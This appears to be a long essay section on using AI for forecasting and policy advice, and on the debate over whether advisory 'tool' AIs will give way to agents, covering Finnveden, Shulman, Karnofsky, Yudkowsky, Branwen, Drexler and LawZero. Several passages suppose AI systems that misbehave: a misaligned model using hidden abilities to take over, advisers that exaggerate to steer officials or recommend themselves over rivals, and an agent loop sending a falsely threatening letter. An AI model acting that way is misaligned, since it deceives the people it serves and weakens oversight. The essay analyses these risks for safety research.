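LawZero's plan depends on a new kind of model. Another group of researchers would instead work with the general models that companies already have, and try to make them good at understanding the world before they become good at building dangerous things. People could then use the models' forecasts and advice to get through the later, riskier stages of AI development. This approach, a form of differential development, doesn't require a model without goals, so its supporters need some other way to know when they can trust the advice.

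Lukas Finnveden makes the case at length in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by the research organization Forethought. "Epistemics" here means the ways a society finds things out, including scientific research, forecasting and the news. Other supporters include the researcher Carl Shulman, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has also written for Forethought, and Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. They disagree about how far anyone can separate understanding from general ability, and about which uses of AI to speed up.

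### Avoidable errors

Finnveden wants better advice mainly because he thinks the worst outcomes would mostly be mistakes. Very few powerful people want AI systems to seize control or humanity to die out. If either happens, he thinks the most likely cause is that people underestimated the danger. He says his own probability of an AI takeover would fall by more than half if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

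This is a personal estimate, and it assumes that people already hold accurate beliefs. A good forecasting tool only makes that more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that decision-makers have a 20% chance of being well calibrated, and that the risk of a takeover is 8% if they are and 23% if they aren't. The overall risk is then 20%, and accurate beliefs would more than halve it, as Finnveden says. If better tools raise the chance of accurate beliefs from 20% to 30%, the overall risk falls to 18.5%. That would still be a large benefit for a modest research program, but much smaller than halving the risk.

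Even 18.5% may be too optimistic, because a society whose leaders judge AI risk well probably has other strengths, such as competent regulators, that would account for some of the difference between 8% and 23%. The same distinction between conditional and causal forecasts made the border-closure forecast hard to use.

In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*, a July 2024 podcast interview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Shulman gives COVID-19 as an example of an avoidable disaster. He puts the economic damage at more than $10 trillion and argues that spending $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. He imagines trustworthy AI advisers at every level of government. A local official who might otherwise play down an outbreak to protect his career could follow the advice and point to it if blamed. National leaders could see how a delay would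 hurt them, and voters would know if a politician had ignored the best available estimate.

But Shulman also says that people who studied pandemics already knew that coronaviruses were a serious danger. Governments had a rough forecast and did too little with it. His example therefore supports the need for advice that people trust and face consequences for ignoring more than the need for greater accuracy.

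Competition can also lead people who see the danger clearly into disaster. Two companies may both know that racing is dangerous and race anyway because each expects the other to continue, and accurate beliefs don't remove that incentive. Finnveden's argument is strongest where the people who decide would also suffer the consequences and could avoid them by acting alone.

### Understanding and building

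Finnveden distinguishes understanding, which includes forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from building, which includes coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He suspects, but is not confident, that it would be good for understanding to advance ahead of building, because new technologies can cause accidents or help people make weapons. He names four differences between the two kinds of work but says all four have exceptions.

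The most important difference is feedback. A programmer can run a piece of code and see at once whether it works. An adviser who recommends closing a border may wait a year for the result, and never learns what would have happened with the border open. Current AI methods rely heavily on plentiful feedback, so this difference suggests that understanding will fall behind. In *Project ideas*, an earlier list of possible projects, Finnveden also finds it plausible that creating frightening technologies has better feedback than working out good policies for handling them.

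Builders can also use precise mathematical models more often. An engineer can simulate thousands of turbine blades before making one, and an AI system can learn from the simulations. Nobody has a comparable simulation of a coalition government, so this difference also favors building.

The third difference is that technology is more specialized, while understanding draws on messy evidence from many fields. This is a difficulty for the proposal, because it makes it easier to advance technology alone than understanding alone. A company could train a system to design proteins without including any data on elections. A system that forecasts a pandemic needs information about viruses, airlines, ministries and public opinion, and a model with that much breadth is already close to a general one.

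Politics is the most promising of the four for Finnveden's purposes. People who forecast the effects of a tax often want a particular answer for political reasons. Engineers seldom need methods to correct for that bias, so work on those methods should improve understanding much more than the ability to build things.

The four differences are better evidence that understanding will lag than that anyone can prevent the lag. Finnveden could accept this, because an ability that would catch up by itself wouldn't need special effort. But he still needs work that helps understanding more than building. His leading candidate is research on getting reliable answers from AI when people can't check them directly. This includes work on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem LawZero also faces, and on scalable oversight, which usually means giving human supervisors AI assistance so they can judge systems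 more capable than themselves. Both should help most where feedback is poor.

Finnveden illustrates the problem with an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful ways of reasoning about the world, but its developers would see only predicted prices and couldn't use what it had learned for anything else. He would rather draw out abilities that models already have than add new ones. A misaligned model (one whose goals conflict with those of the people using it) could probably use its hidden abilities to try to take over, so it is safer if people know about those abilities and can use them too.

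Finnveden concedes that drawing out abilities would also speed up AI research somewhat. He accepts this because he thinks developers can probably reach dangerous models by scaling up and adjusting existing ones, with or without better reasoning. He would limit the speedup by concentrating on neglected uses such as forecasting and avoiding commercially attractive ones such as coding. This seems sensible for work on political bias, but less convincing for a method that teaches models to reason well from scarce evidence, since a company could use the same method to design its next model.

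### Applications instead of abilities

Shulman doubts that the abilities behind forecasting and advice are very distinct from other abilities. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he points out that an AI agent writing software has to predict whether the program will work and how often it will crash. Nearly every task involves predicting the results of one's actions, so general improvements in capability provide much of what makes a good forecaster. He makes a partial exception for long-range forecasting, which needs its own training and tests because the outcomes arrive too slowly. Gooen likewise sees no clear line between AI forecasting technology and improvements that make language models better at general reasoning.

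If they are right, developers can't push a model's understanding far ahead of its other abilities, but they can still choose what to build with the model. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) proposes speeding up particular applications of AI that reduce the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. Besides forecasting and advice, these applications include negotiation tools and systems for checking that countries keep to a treaty, which address the racing problem that accurate beliefs don't solve. They also include automated research on AI safety, which would probably count as building under Finnveden's division.

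They argue that bringing an important application forward by even a short time can matter a great deal when AI is improving quickly, because it can change which ability arrives first. They don't expect gains of decades, because companies will eventually build most valuable things. The gain might be only weeks or months for an obviously profitable application, and many months or even years for one that companies neglect. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI would let amateurs design a dangerous virus from month 20, and that a system to stop laboratories from synthesizing such viruses would be ready in month 23. Bringing the screening system forward by four months would make it ready in month 19, before amateurs could design the virus.

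A general improvement in AI models would not reliably have this effect. If it brought both dates forward by four months, the virus would still come first. The work has to be specific to the protective application, for example collecting its training data, building its interface or persuading laboratories to install it. Much of that work has little to do with what happens inside a model, so the argument can hold despite Shulman's doubts.

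Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that people can usually speed up a helpful application without anyone's permission, but delaying a harmful one may require wide agreement. They think that about 30% of the people working on existential risk should be doing this now, and that the share could reasonably pass half once the applications become important.

Gooen is interested in automating the whole process of analysis, from gathering data and asking experts to building numerical models and presenting the results. He expects ordinary software to use AI forecasts to estimate budgets or insurance claims, and thinks this could spread AI forecasts far more widely than prediction markets have spread human ones. As a safeguard, he suggests that developers use their forecasting tools to judge whether improving the tools further would do harm. This would help only if the tools were already good at predicting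 their own effects and the developers were willing to stop.

### Advice on when to slow down

Many of these researchers expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. One of the most valuable things an adviser could do is tell people whether and when to slow it down.

Shulman argues that a six-month pause would achieve much more once AI can automate AI research than it would years earlier. At that point, having six months instead of two to make a system safe could determine whether people keep control of it. If the companies most worried about AI pause voluntarily, those least worried gain ground, and the cautious companies may lose their chance to pause later. He would prefer a binding agreement among the major powers, close to the point where AI takes over AI research.

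Someone has to recognize that point, and the hope is that governments and companies will by then rely on AI systems for policy analysis. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would probably end badly, a system good at such analysis should be able to predict this and warn against it. If rival companies and countries each got the same warning from a system they trusted, they would have a reason to slow down together.

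Advisers would have to reach this level before the intelligence explosion was well under way, and the feedback problem makes that doubtful. No such explosion has happened, so an adviser's credibility would have to come from its record on other difficult questions. Shulman suggests testing whether methods of reasoning would have anticipated past surprises, such as quantum mechanics, from the evidence available beforehand. Success would be encouraging, but a method that did well on the history of physics could still produce bad judgments about a race between companies.

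Commercial pressure is a more immediate concern. A company that makes its money from new models has a motive to train away advice against building them. This could also happen unintentionally, because ordinary training would make such warnings rarer if human raters marked them down as alarmist or unhelpful. The company could then truthfully report that its model had not advised slowing down. In a related example from Shulman, someone asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and it recommends a rule that favors OpenAI. The person asking would have good reason to doubt the advice even if it were right.

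Shulman's remedy is to have people with opposing interests train or inspect their own systems. If conservatives, progressives and rival governments all trained models for predictive accuracy and got the same answer, the agreement would be evidence that no one group had rigged the answer. It would be weaker evidence that the answer was true, since models that learn from the same internet can share its mistakes. The remedy also assumes every side has enough technical skill to train or audit a model. Shulman thinks the hardest case is when a single company or country has a large lead, because it may refuse to hand over the model that gives it its bargaining power. He suggests that a weaker model could still test the stronger one's arguments, because checking an argument is often easier than finding it.

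AI advisers might also give conflicting advice. Cautious people could choose systems that warn them, while ambitious people choose ones that encourage them. If the cautious group then slowed down, it would lose its position without slowing anyone else.

### Work that lasts

A small team can easily make improvements to a forecasting system that matter for a few months. Finnveden proposes two tests for whether an improvement will matter for longer. It should address a problem that more computing power won't soon solve anyway, and that companies aren't already paying to solve.

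The first test comes from the bitter lesson, AI researchers' observation that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to overtake those that rely on human knowledge. A scaffold that forces a model to look up past frequencies, list arguments, and then average its estimates would probably fail this test. Finnveden expects later systems to move freely between such steps without fixed instructions. Automatic question writing does better, because more computing power produces more questions to learn from.

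General-purpose agents fail the second test because companies already had huge incentives to build them in 2024. Research on training models with artificial data fails it too, and Finnveden also avoids it because it would be very useful for making AI more capable in general.

He is enthusiastic about experiments on which arguments and kinds of conversation with AI lead people toward the truth. These experiments pass both tests reasonably well, and they need to start early. Researchers can train a model only on old data and ask it about events it hasn't seen, but they can't erase a person's memory of the past two years. Studies of how people use AI forecasts therefore have to wait to see how the forecasts turn out.

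Work on forecasting accuracy now looks weaker on the second test than it did in 2024. FutureSearch and Preseen sell machine forecasts, and financial traders have reason to pay for good ones. Shulman expected this, and thought that predicting the social and political effects of policies could be very valuable to the public but was unlikely to attract enormous financing. The neglected work is therefore more likely to be on long-range questions, public policy and the honesty of advice than on next quarter's inflation figures.

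Finnveden sees some value even in work that doesn't last. The people involved gain skills they can apply to later models, and an early demonstration can persuade others to prepare.

### Laboratories, governments and the public

The leading AI companies and governments are the most important audience for such demonstrations. Finnveden expects them to have the best models first, and their decisions will affect everyone else. He suggests AI companies start teams to build forecasting and advice tools for their own staff. Outside groups could at least consult those companies, so that someone inside is ready to take over the work if outsiders can no longer compete. He would wait longer before working with governments because he expects more friction there, but he holds this view weakly.

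Finnveden isn't sure that demonstrations would persuade anyone. Officials may judge AI by their general impression of how clever it is and ignore forecasting scores. Human forecasting tournaments have also had little effect on most professions, despite good methods. He guesses that those methods help, but not enough for an outsider using them to beat an experienced professional who doesn't. He expects AI to spread more easily because developers already measure it with numerical scores and its advantages over human experts will eventually become too large to ignore.

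Finnveden proposes a non-partisan government agency that would use advanced AI to advise on policy. His model is the Congressional Budget Office, which the United States set up in the 1970s to make Congress less dependent on the executive branch for budget figures. In one survey he cites, more than 30 economists agreed that the office's forecasts of both parties' proposals had been credible, and none disagreed. An AI agency could similarly make government less dependent on advice from AI companies or the party in power. Alternatively, a non-partisan body could check that the AI systems government already uses are neutral and honest.

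He argues for setting up such institutions early. Before anyone knows which side an AI method will favor, people of all parties may agree to give its conclusions some weight. Once the method has contradicted them, they have a reason to reject it. But people already ask chatbots about disputed political questions every day, so some of this ignorance is gone. The ignorance may last longer for new kinds of analysis than for well-known models.

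Independent groups could also test how truthful AI systems are, and the Forethought essay suggests several ways to do it. Evaluators could count how many of a system's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and look for contradictions between its answers to different audiences. They could ask pairs of similar questions, only one of which touches its developer's commercial interests, and check whether that answer is more evasive. They could also test whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing it with the system. The paired questions would be especially useful for addressing the worry about advice on slowing down, because they could show whether a model reports serious danger in a rival's plans but none in the same plans from its own developer.

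Shulman thinks evaluating models' honesty suits small organizations, which can't match the resources of the large AI companies but can be independent of them. In 2024 he said that nobody was doing it in a good, systematic way. Finnveden warns against going straight from measurement to law. A ban on blatant falsehoods by AI could help if judges applied it fairly, but a government could also use it against its opponents.

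Public forecasting could also be redesigned. Tournaments and prediction markets reward accuracy to attract participants. Those rewards also make forecasters compete, so they repeat one another's research and have little incentive to explain their reasoning. Betting markets also favor questions that people want to bet on. AI systems don't need prizes, so a platform built around them could divide a hard question among many copies of a model, check and store what each one finds, and publish the evidence behind every probability. It could focus mainly on questions of public importance, such as whether two countries would keep to an AI agreement.

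This design gives up the financial reward that a market offers for spotting errors in the consensus, and many copies of one model may all make the same error. A public platform would need to include different models or assign some systems to challenge the conclusions of others. It would also need funding from someone with no stake in the answers, which makes grants safer than sponsorship from an AI company.

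Some parts of this program existed by August 2024. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had paid FutureSearch to develop tests of AI forecasting. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was running a series of contests for bots, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had teams working on scalable oversight.

### When AI does the building

The program changes if AI systems can do most of the work of building AI advisers. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that the main obstacle two years earlier was the quality of the underlying models, but that many useful tools would probably work now if someone built them. The shortage of builders should also ease as AI takes over research and software development. Anyone with a large enough computing budget could then get strong forecasting and advice tools built quickly.

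Computing power then becomes one of the scarce resources. AI companies, governments and rich charitable funders have the best access to it, but Forethought notes that they may not currently see these tools as a priority. Part of the work is therefore to persuade them and help them judge which tools are worth having. One reason to start early also becomes stronger. If many abilities arrive within a short period, their order matters more, and that order depends on where people direct computing power.

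People tend to adopt tools they trust and to trust tools that many others use, so an early product can become hard to replace. Forethought worries that a mediocre adviser could win this position and then keep it by recommending itself over its rivals. An adviser serving someone's political agenda could do the same. Building a good tool for judging what is misinformation currently takes editorial judgment and expertise, which responsible groups tend to have more of. Automation may remove this protection by replacing that expertise with computing power, which is available to responsible and irresponsible groups alike.

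The trust also has to be justified, and for some kinds of advice nobody knows how to check whether it is. Forecasts are the easiest to check, because events eventually settle most questions and everyone can see a good record. Long-range forecasts are harder, and philosophical and conceptual advice is harder still, because people often can't tell an argument that clarifies from one that merely satisfies them. If automated researchers improve an adviser by asking which answers people like, it may become very persuasive but subtly wrong. Using a second AI system as judge doesn't solve the problem, since its own errors could grow with each round of improvement.

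Forethought recommends starting now on work that takes human time. People can record how experts reason, or collect examples of wise decisions, before anyone needs them as training data. They can also make AI advisers open to inspection, so that audits can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. Forethought also advises getting early versions into use, which is harder to reconcile with the fear that bad tools will become entrenched. It answers that some tool will have the advantage of coming first anyway, and that careful developers would make things worse by holding back. This is persuasive if the early tool is at least honest, but a careful developer's mediocre product could still block a better one.

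Forethought would like the builders to have both large budgets and a reason to serve the public, but it expects few organizations to have both. As a compromise, it suggests that smaller groups with better incentives publish evaluations of the tools that richer organizations build. That is cheaper than building competing tools, and it would give large developers a reason to make theirs more trustworthy.

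## The case that agents will be built anyway and will prevail

An advisory AI provides no protection once its users replace it with an agent. Critics of both proposals expect this to happen almost everywhere, because an agent does more of the work and may also forecast better. Their argument took shape in 2012, in a dispute that began with a charity review.

### Google Maps and the Rubik's Cube

Holden Karnofsky (2012), co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute was a nonprofit that hoped to work out how to give a superintelligent AI goals in harmony with humanity's. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from such an AI above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He also thought the institute had overlooked a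 safer kind of AI, which he called a tool.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He described a tool and an agent as both starting by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely effects and some alternatives. Nearly all software can already run as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to do the same. Such a system would have no goals, and nobody would need to confine it.

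Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied the same year that the calculation is the hard part. Google Maps has a map of the roads, but nobody has a list of every possible cancer treatment. A useful adviser has to find plans worth scoring, and for hard problems it has to invent new ways of looking for them. He compared this to the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can check a solution by turning the cube, but mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. An adviser on harder problems would be much less like Google Maps, because it would need to do original research and write its own programs.

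Displaying the answer is also harder than it sounds, because the program needs a standard for choosing what to tell the user. If it selects explanations that lead to good results, a false explanation can score higher than a true one. For example, it might exaggerate an outbreak to a health minister because frightened ministers act sooner. If it selects explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs, it might steer the minister toward whatever choice makes the future easiest to predict.

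This reply shows that a good adviser contains a powerful search over plans, but not that the adviser will carry them out. A chess program searches millions of positions without acting on them. The danger comes from the standard that guides the search, and LawZero tries to remove that danger by training its system only for accuracy on a fixed dataset.

Yudkowsky's other point, that most software acts without a person's approval, has aged better. A car adjusts its fuel mix without proposing the change to the driver, and a factory robot moves its own arm. Karnofsky believed that software naturally makes suggestions, but the programs that give advice are just the ones people see.

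### Waiting for approval

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, made the general case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which takes most of its examples from the 2010s. Half of the argument is economic and relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step takes. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision at a trading firm, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed, a limit that doesn't apply to a rival that removes the person.

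In a hypothetical attack, an intruder doubles the number of company computers he controls every five minutes. Within a second, the company's network-defense adviser recommends disconnecting the first one, but it is three in the morning and approval takes 20 minutes, by which time he controls 16. An adviser that responded in a tenth of a second would make almost no difference. With an agent that disconnected the computer without waiting for approval, the company would lose only that one.

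The agent could be much worse than the person at recognizing false alarms and still be cheaper. If each captured computer costs $10,000 to repair, waiting for approval adds $150,000 to the cost of an attack. If wrongly disconnecting a computer costs $2,000, the agent could make 75 such mistakes per attack before it lost its cost advantage. But if the company runs a hospital, and disconnecting the wrong machine does $1 million of harm, one mistake in every six attacks would make the agent more expensive.

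The pressure to use agents is strongest where speed matters and mistakes are easy to undo. High-speed trading and network defense largely fit that description. Closing a border doesn't fit, because a minister can take a day to think without much harm, and a wrong order strands people.

Branwen also gives an example that doesn't depend on speed. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people who weren't grandmasters could add a good deal by choosing among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their opponents made mistakes when approving moves, including slips of the mouse, that a program could exploit.

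Chess has an agreed definition of winning, though. A program may become better than any minister at predicting the effects of closing a border, but its predictions can't determine how many stranded travelers are worth one avoided outbreak. People therefore have a reason to keep making that decision even after they can no longer usefully check the predictions.

People who nearly always approve a machine's suggestions lose the skill to judge them, so they may not really be deciding. Branwen mentions signs that the pressure of operations was turning the US Air Force's drone crews into rubber stamps, while the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop. Even Google Maps supports Karnofsky's argument less well than it first appears. When thousands of drivers follow similar directions, they can all end up with slower journeys, a complaint often heard in Los Angeles.

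This pressure should grow as AI improves. Genewein and colleagues expect cheap AI to take over a large share of intellectual work, and point out that any work still requiring people would become an economic bottleneck. As the rest of the process improves, a company gains more by automating the approval step too.

### Choosing what to learn

Branwen also argues, more surprisingly, that a tool will be worse than an agent even at predicting. Learning involves choosing which examples to study, how long to spend on each and what experiment to run next. A system that learns to make these choices well should learn more from the same effort.

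Suppose a laboratory knows that a new battery catches fire somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the temperature to within one degree. Testing batteries at random temperatures would take roughly 1,000 tests. A program that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs about ten, because each test halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024. For a permitted error of ε, as a fraction of the range, the number of tests falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Branwen cites this result for a toy problem, and noisy real experiments would usually gain less.

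An agent that chooses its own experience can also learn what existing records leave out. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so data on their behavior contain few examples of such mistakes, and a predictor trained on those data may fail badly in unusual conditions. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game contained.

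An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it is a tool, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. This proof is correct but not very informative, because training may not find the best possible agent. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train.

Most of the choices on his list also happen inside a computer. A program can decide which pictures to study without controlling a bank account, for example. He answers that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its surroundings, only many layers, and that a system can do more the more layers it controls. That may be right, but we can't tell from it how much each layer adds. A forecaster's predictions would probably improve a great deal if it could order battery tests, but might not improve at all if it could sign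 contracts with the battery supplier.

Karnofsky had already suggested a compromise in 2012, in which a tool could have a few safe ways to collect data, report what other data would be useful, and get permission for further kinds of collection as each proved safe. Machine forecasters that search the web already choose some of their own evidence in this way.

LawZero can compromise less, because consequence-invariant training rules out feedback from the world during a training run. A competitor that tests its guesses as it learns may therefore improve faster. Branwen's argument is a reason to expect this disadvantage, but it includes no estimate of how large the disadvantage would be.

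His prediction about what companies would do has held up well. Booth (2025), in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*, credits their use of reinforcement learning on multi-step problems with record results in programming and scientific reasoning. Companies now put so much effort into this second stage of training that it is harder to believe a reply some defenders of tools used to give, that a language model gets nearly all its ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text and that agency adds only a little.

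### The loop

Someone can also turn a finished predictor into an agent without retraining it. A short program lists some possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carries out the one with the highest probability. It then adds the result to the record and repeats.

Say the goal is to get a customer to pay an overdue bill this week. The predictor gives a 40% chance of success for a polite reminder, 55% for a phone call and 80% for a letter that falsely threatens criminal prosecution (these figures are also invented). All three forecasts may be honest and well calibrated. The program sends the letter because payment is the only goal it was given.

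This step doesn't require a reckless user either. *Tools want to become agents* describes how good advice might lead to it. A manager asks a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources she has. Her most effective resource is the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge. She could forbid such plans, but she would then have to accept a worse one, and her competitors might not do the same.

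*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that developers may not get to choose whether their AIs become agents. It argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its developers want, and that developers want agents anyway because their customers do. The claim about training applies to the general models behind today's machine forecasters, but not to a predictor like LawZero's.

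*llms as a planning overhang* considers speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools, the opposite of what the rest of the debate concludes. If language models become excellent planners while agents remain rare, unused planning ability builds up, and the first serious agents will get all of it at once. Speeding up agents would let them arrive while they are still weak. This worry is somewhat weaker now that companies turn each new model into an agent almost immediately. It would become stronger again if governments held back agents for a decade while forecasting models kept improving, and the restriction then collapsed.

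### General ability without a general agent

One reply accepts agents but denies that anyone needs a single agent that does everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, which he called comprehensive AI services. One service translates, another designs engines, and others develop new services. Together they could do any task that a general agent could, because the system could build a new service for any new task. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and AI research itself could run on specialized tools.

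Drexler argues that people would rarely find it worthwhile to hand over their strategic decisions. He also distinguishes taking part in a process from guiding and monitoring it, which he thinks people can do from outside without slowing it down. At the company with the intruder, for example, staff could decide in advance that the system may disconnect any office laptop at once but must wake someone before touching a machine in an operating room. The company would get nearly all the speed of an agent while giving the system authority over only a small set of actions.

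This seems to describe sensible practice better than it predicted where AI would go. A single general model now translates, writes software and makes forecasts, and companies sell it as an agent for all three. Drexler warned that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also thought that competition might favor advisers whose messages are appealing in harmful ways. His argument shows that people could get general ability without a general agent, but Branwen's was about whether they would choose to.

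### Agency in readable code

LawZero has moved partway toward the critics' position. In June 2025, Bengio told Booth that people don't need agentic systems to get the benefits of AI. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he accepted that the world is demanding agents, and said he could have been clearer that his predictor was only a beginning. LawZero would first use it to check the actions of other companies' agents, and then build an agent around it.

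That agent would work much like the bill collector's loop, except that the program would query the predictor for the probability that each action both achieves the user's goal and meets a safety goal. If the safety goal excluded lying to customers, the threatening letter would score close to zero. Bengio and colleagues describe this as putting any agency in explicit code that people can audit, with the predictor as its guardrail.

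Readable code is easier to audit than a goal spread across billions of network weights. But an auditor would learn the question the program is written to answer, not which plan it will pick. "Choose the best of a million plans" is a short instruction with an unpredictable result. A wider search is also more likely to turn up actions that the predictor has misjudged. Suppose that one in every 10,000 actions considered is harmful but rated safe. A program that considers ten actions will seldom encounter one, but a program that considers 100,000 should encounter about ten, and it will choose one of them if harmful shortcuts are also effective.

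Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics could give an agent similar guarantees if the predictor's training were changed somewhat. The July paper doesn't cover such agents, so the agent that would meet market demand is, for now, the least supported part of the plan.

Some researchers accept that tools will turn into agents but still want a predictor at the core. They argue that a capable system is easier to make safe if it has no strong preferences of its own and takes its goal from a sentence that people can read and change. This is a persuasive reason to prefer such an agent to one with strong preferences. But the design doesn't protect against someone who changes the sentence, and anyone who knows how to build the safer agent can also build the other kind.

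### Money and time

None of this matters much if the predictor arrives after the important decisions have been made. When LawZero launched, it had raised nearly $30 million from backers including Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. Booth compared this with the roughly $200 billion that the technology giants had spent on AI in 2024. At that rate, they spent as much as LawZero had raised about every 80 minutes.

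By the spring of 2026, according to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million. It hoped to raise hundreds of millions with government support, and would need billions to train a model comparable to the leading ones. Meanwhile, its competitors have kept advancing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade.

LawZero doesn't have to match the whole industry, so the comparison is a little unfair. Bengio says it can reuse most of the techniques and data behind today's models, mainly changing the training objective and the format of the data. If a small model worked well as a guardrail, a large company might pay for a bigger one. He expected the next year or two to go into engineering and a convincing demonstration, and LawZero needs more computing power and staff for both. Meanwhile, the leading companies are trying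 to get their current models to design the next ones, which Bengio calls the most dangerous bet they are making. If they succeed even partly, LawZero will have less time than it has planned for.

Bengio also claims that his approach may produce AI that is more capable as well as more honest. Wiblin asked why, in that case, the companies weren't funding it. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy keeping up with one another to consider a different method. The first explanation no longer applies, because the paper came out in July. The second is plausible, but it counts against the plan, because competition is likely to get fiercer. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might gamble on a new method. Bengio thought this plausible, but neither named a company that might do so.

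Bengio answers the objection that he may be too late by saying that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, and that it would be foolish to put all the money into patching current systems. This is a good argument for funding LawZero but a much weaker one for relying on it. The project doesn't need a high chance of success to be worth $35 million, and other work can continue alongside it. But a government that held off regulating agents because it expected a safe alternative would need to know that the alternative was likely to arrive, and Bengio doesn't claim to know that.

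### Rules that could change the outcome

Karnofsky acknowledged in 2012 that a race for power would lead some people to build agents regardless of advice. He replied that these people would also ignore theories of safe goals, and he proposed security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents. Branwen grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure toward agents to remain. *llms as a planning overhang* argues that restrictions are unlikely to hold because researchers love making things.

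A general ban on agents would be difficult to write, let alone enforce. The loop that turns a predictor into an agent is a short program, and anyone with access to a good predictor could run it privately. Rules about particular actions look more practical. An exchange can refuse orders that no person has approved, and a hospital regulator can require a human signature before a system changes a patient's treatment.

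Such rules would also change the incentives. A trading firm that waits for human approval loses to rivals that don't, but if every firm on the exchange has to wait, waiting puts none of them at a disadvantage. This works as long as traders can't move to an exchange without the rule. Armies and countries racing to build stronger AI would need a treaty instead, because no exchange can impose the rule on them.

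Bengio described a simple agreement to Wiblin. Countries that develop advanced AI would agree to do it safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share the benefits. He would start with a group of democracies if the whole world won't join. He now thinks that a small group seizing power with AI is probably more likely than AI escaping control, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent the escape. An honest predictor might be very useful to such a group.

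The treaty doesn't ban agents, and how much regulation the route needs depends on how the predictor is used. If forecasters and advisers are meant to replace general agents, governments would have to stop companies from selling a product that customers want and can easily assemble themselves. Inspectors would also struggle to tell from outside whether a data center was running a forecaster or an agent. If the predictor is used as a guardrail, the rule only has to require agents to pass an independent check before they do certain things. A half-second check would leave the network defender with almost all of his advantage over the intruder, so companies would have much less reason to fight or evade the rule.

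## Can forecasting skill be built without general ability?

Forecasting skill can be built without general ability for some subjects. Computers have forecast the weather for decades using programs that can't read text. These programs receive the same kinds of measurement every day, and meteorologists soon find out whether each forecast was right. But questions such as whether a border will close or a coalition will fall have few close precedents, and the evidence is scattered across news reports, speeches and laws. Forecasters call work on such questions judgmental forecasting. The machines that do it run on the same large language models as the rest of the AI industry, as the Hindustan Times reported in September 2026.

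### One question from start to finish

In an example from Astral Codex Ten, FutureSearch's program began an $8 forecast about colds by splitting the research among its three subagents. It was soon looking into whether ordinary homes could adopt a new air-cleaning standard by 2040. Its answer listed four obstacles. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of vaccine research have failed to stop them. The project's timetable leaves little room for delay. People may not bother with a daily nasal spray for a mild illness. The United States doesn't routinely count colds, so it may be impossible to show that they have halved.

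The 50 years of failed vaccines give a base rate, which is how often similar efforts have succeeded. The project also has to get past every obstacle, so each one lowers its overall chance of success. If it had a 40% chance (an invented figure) of getting past each of three obstacles, given success at the earlier ones, its overall chance would be 6.4%, close to the program's 7%.

In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, the British company Mantic explains the later steps. Its search agents gather material and condense it into a prompt, which a separate model turns into a probability. To forecast whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, the agents would look for military movements in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and news of Venezuela's economy. The predicting model then describes several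 scenarios, gives each a weight, and estimates when an attack would come in each. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it gives a 30% weight to a rapid escalation, with an 80% chance of an attack by the deadline, and 70% to a long standoff, with a 10% chance. The forecast is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%.

Many systems average forecasts from several models. If one model gives 90% and another 50%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Because the Brier score squares the error, an averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, but it scores no better if the forecasts are identical. Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that combining them helped little. Its best mix of five forecasts used two from a model it had trained itself and one each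 from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

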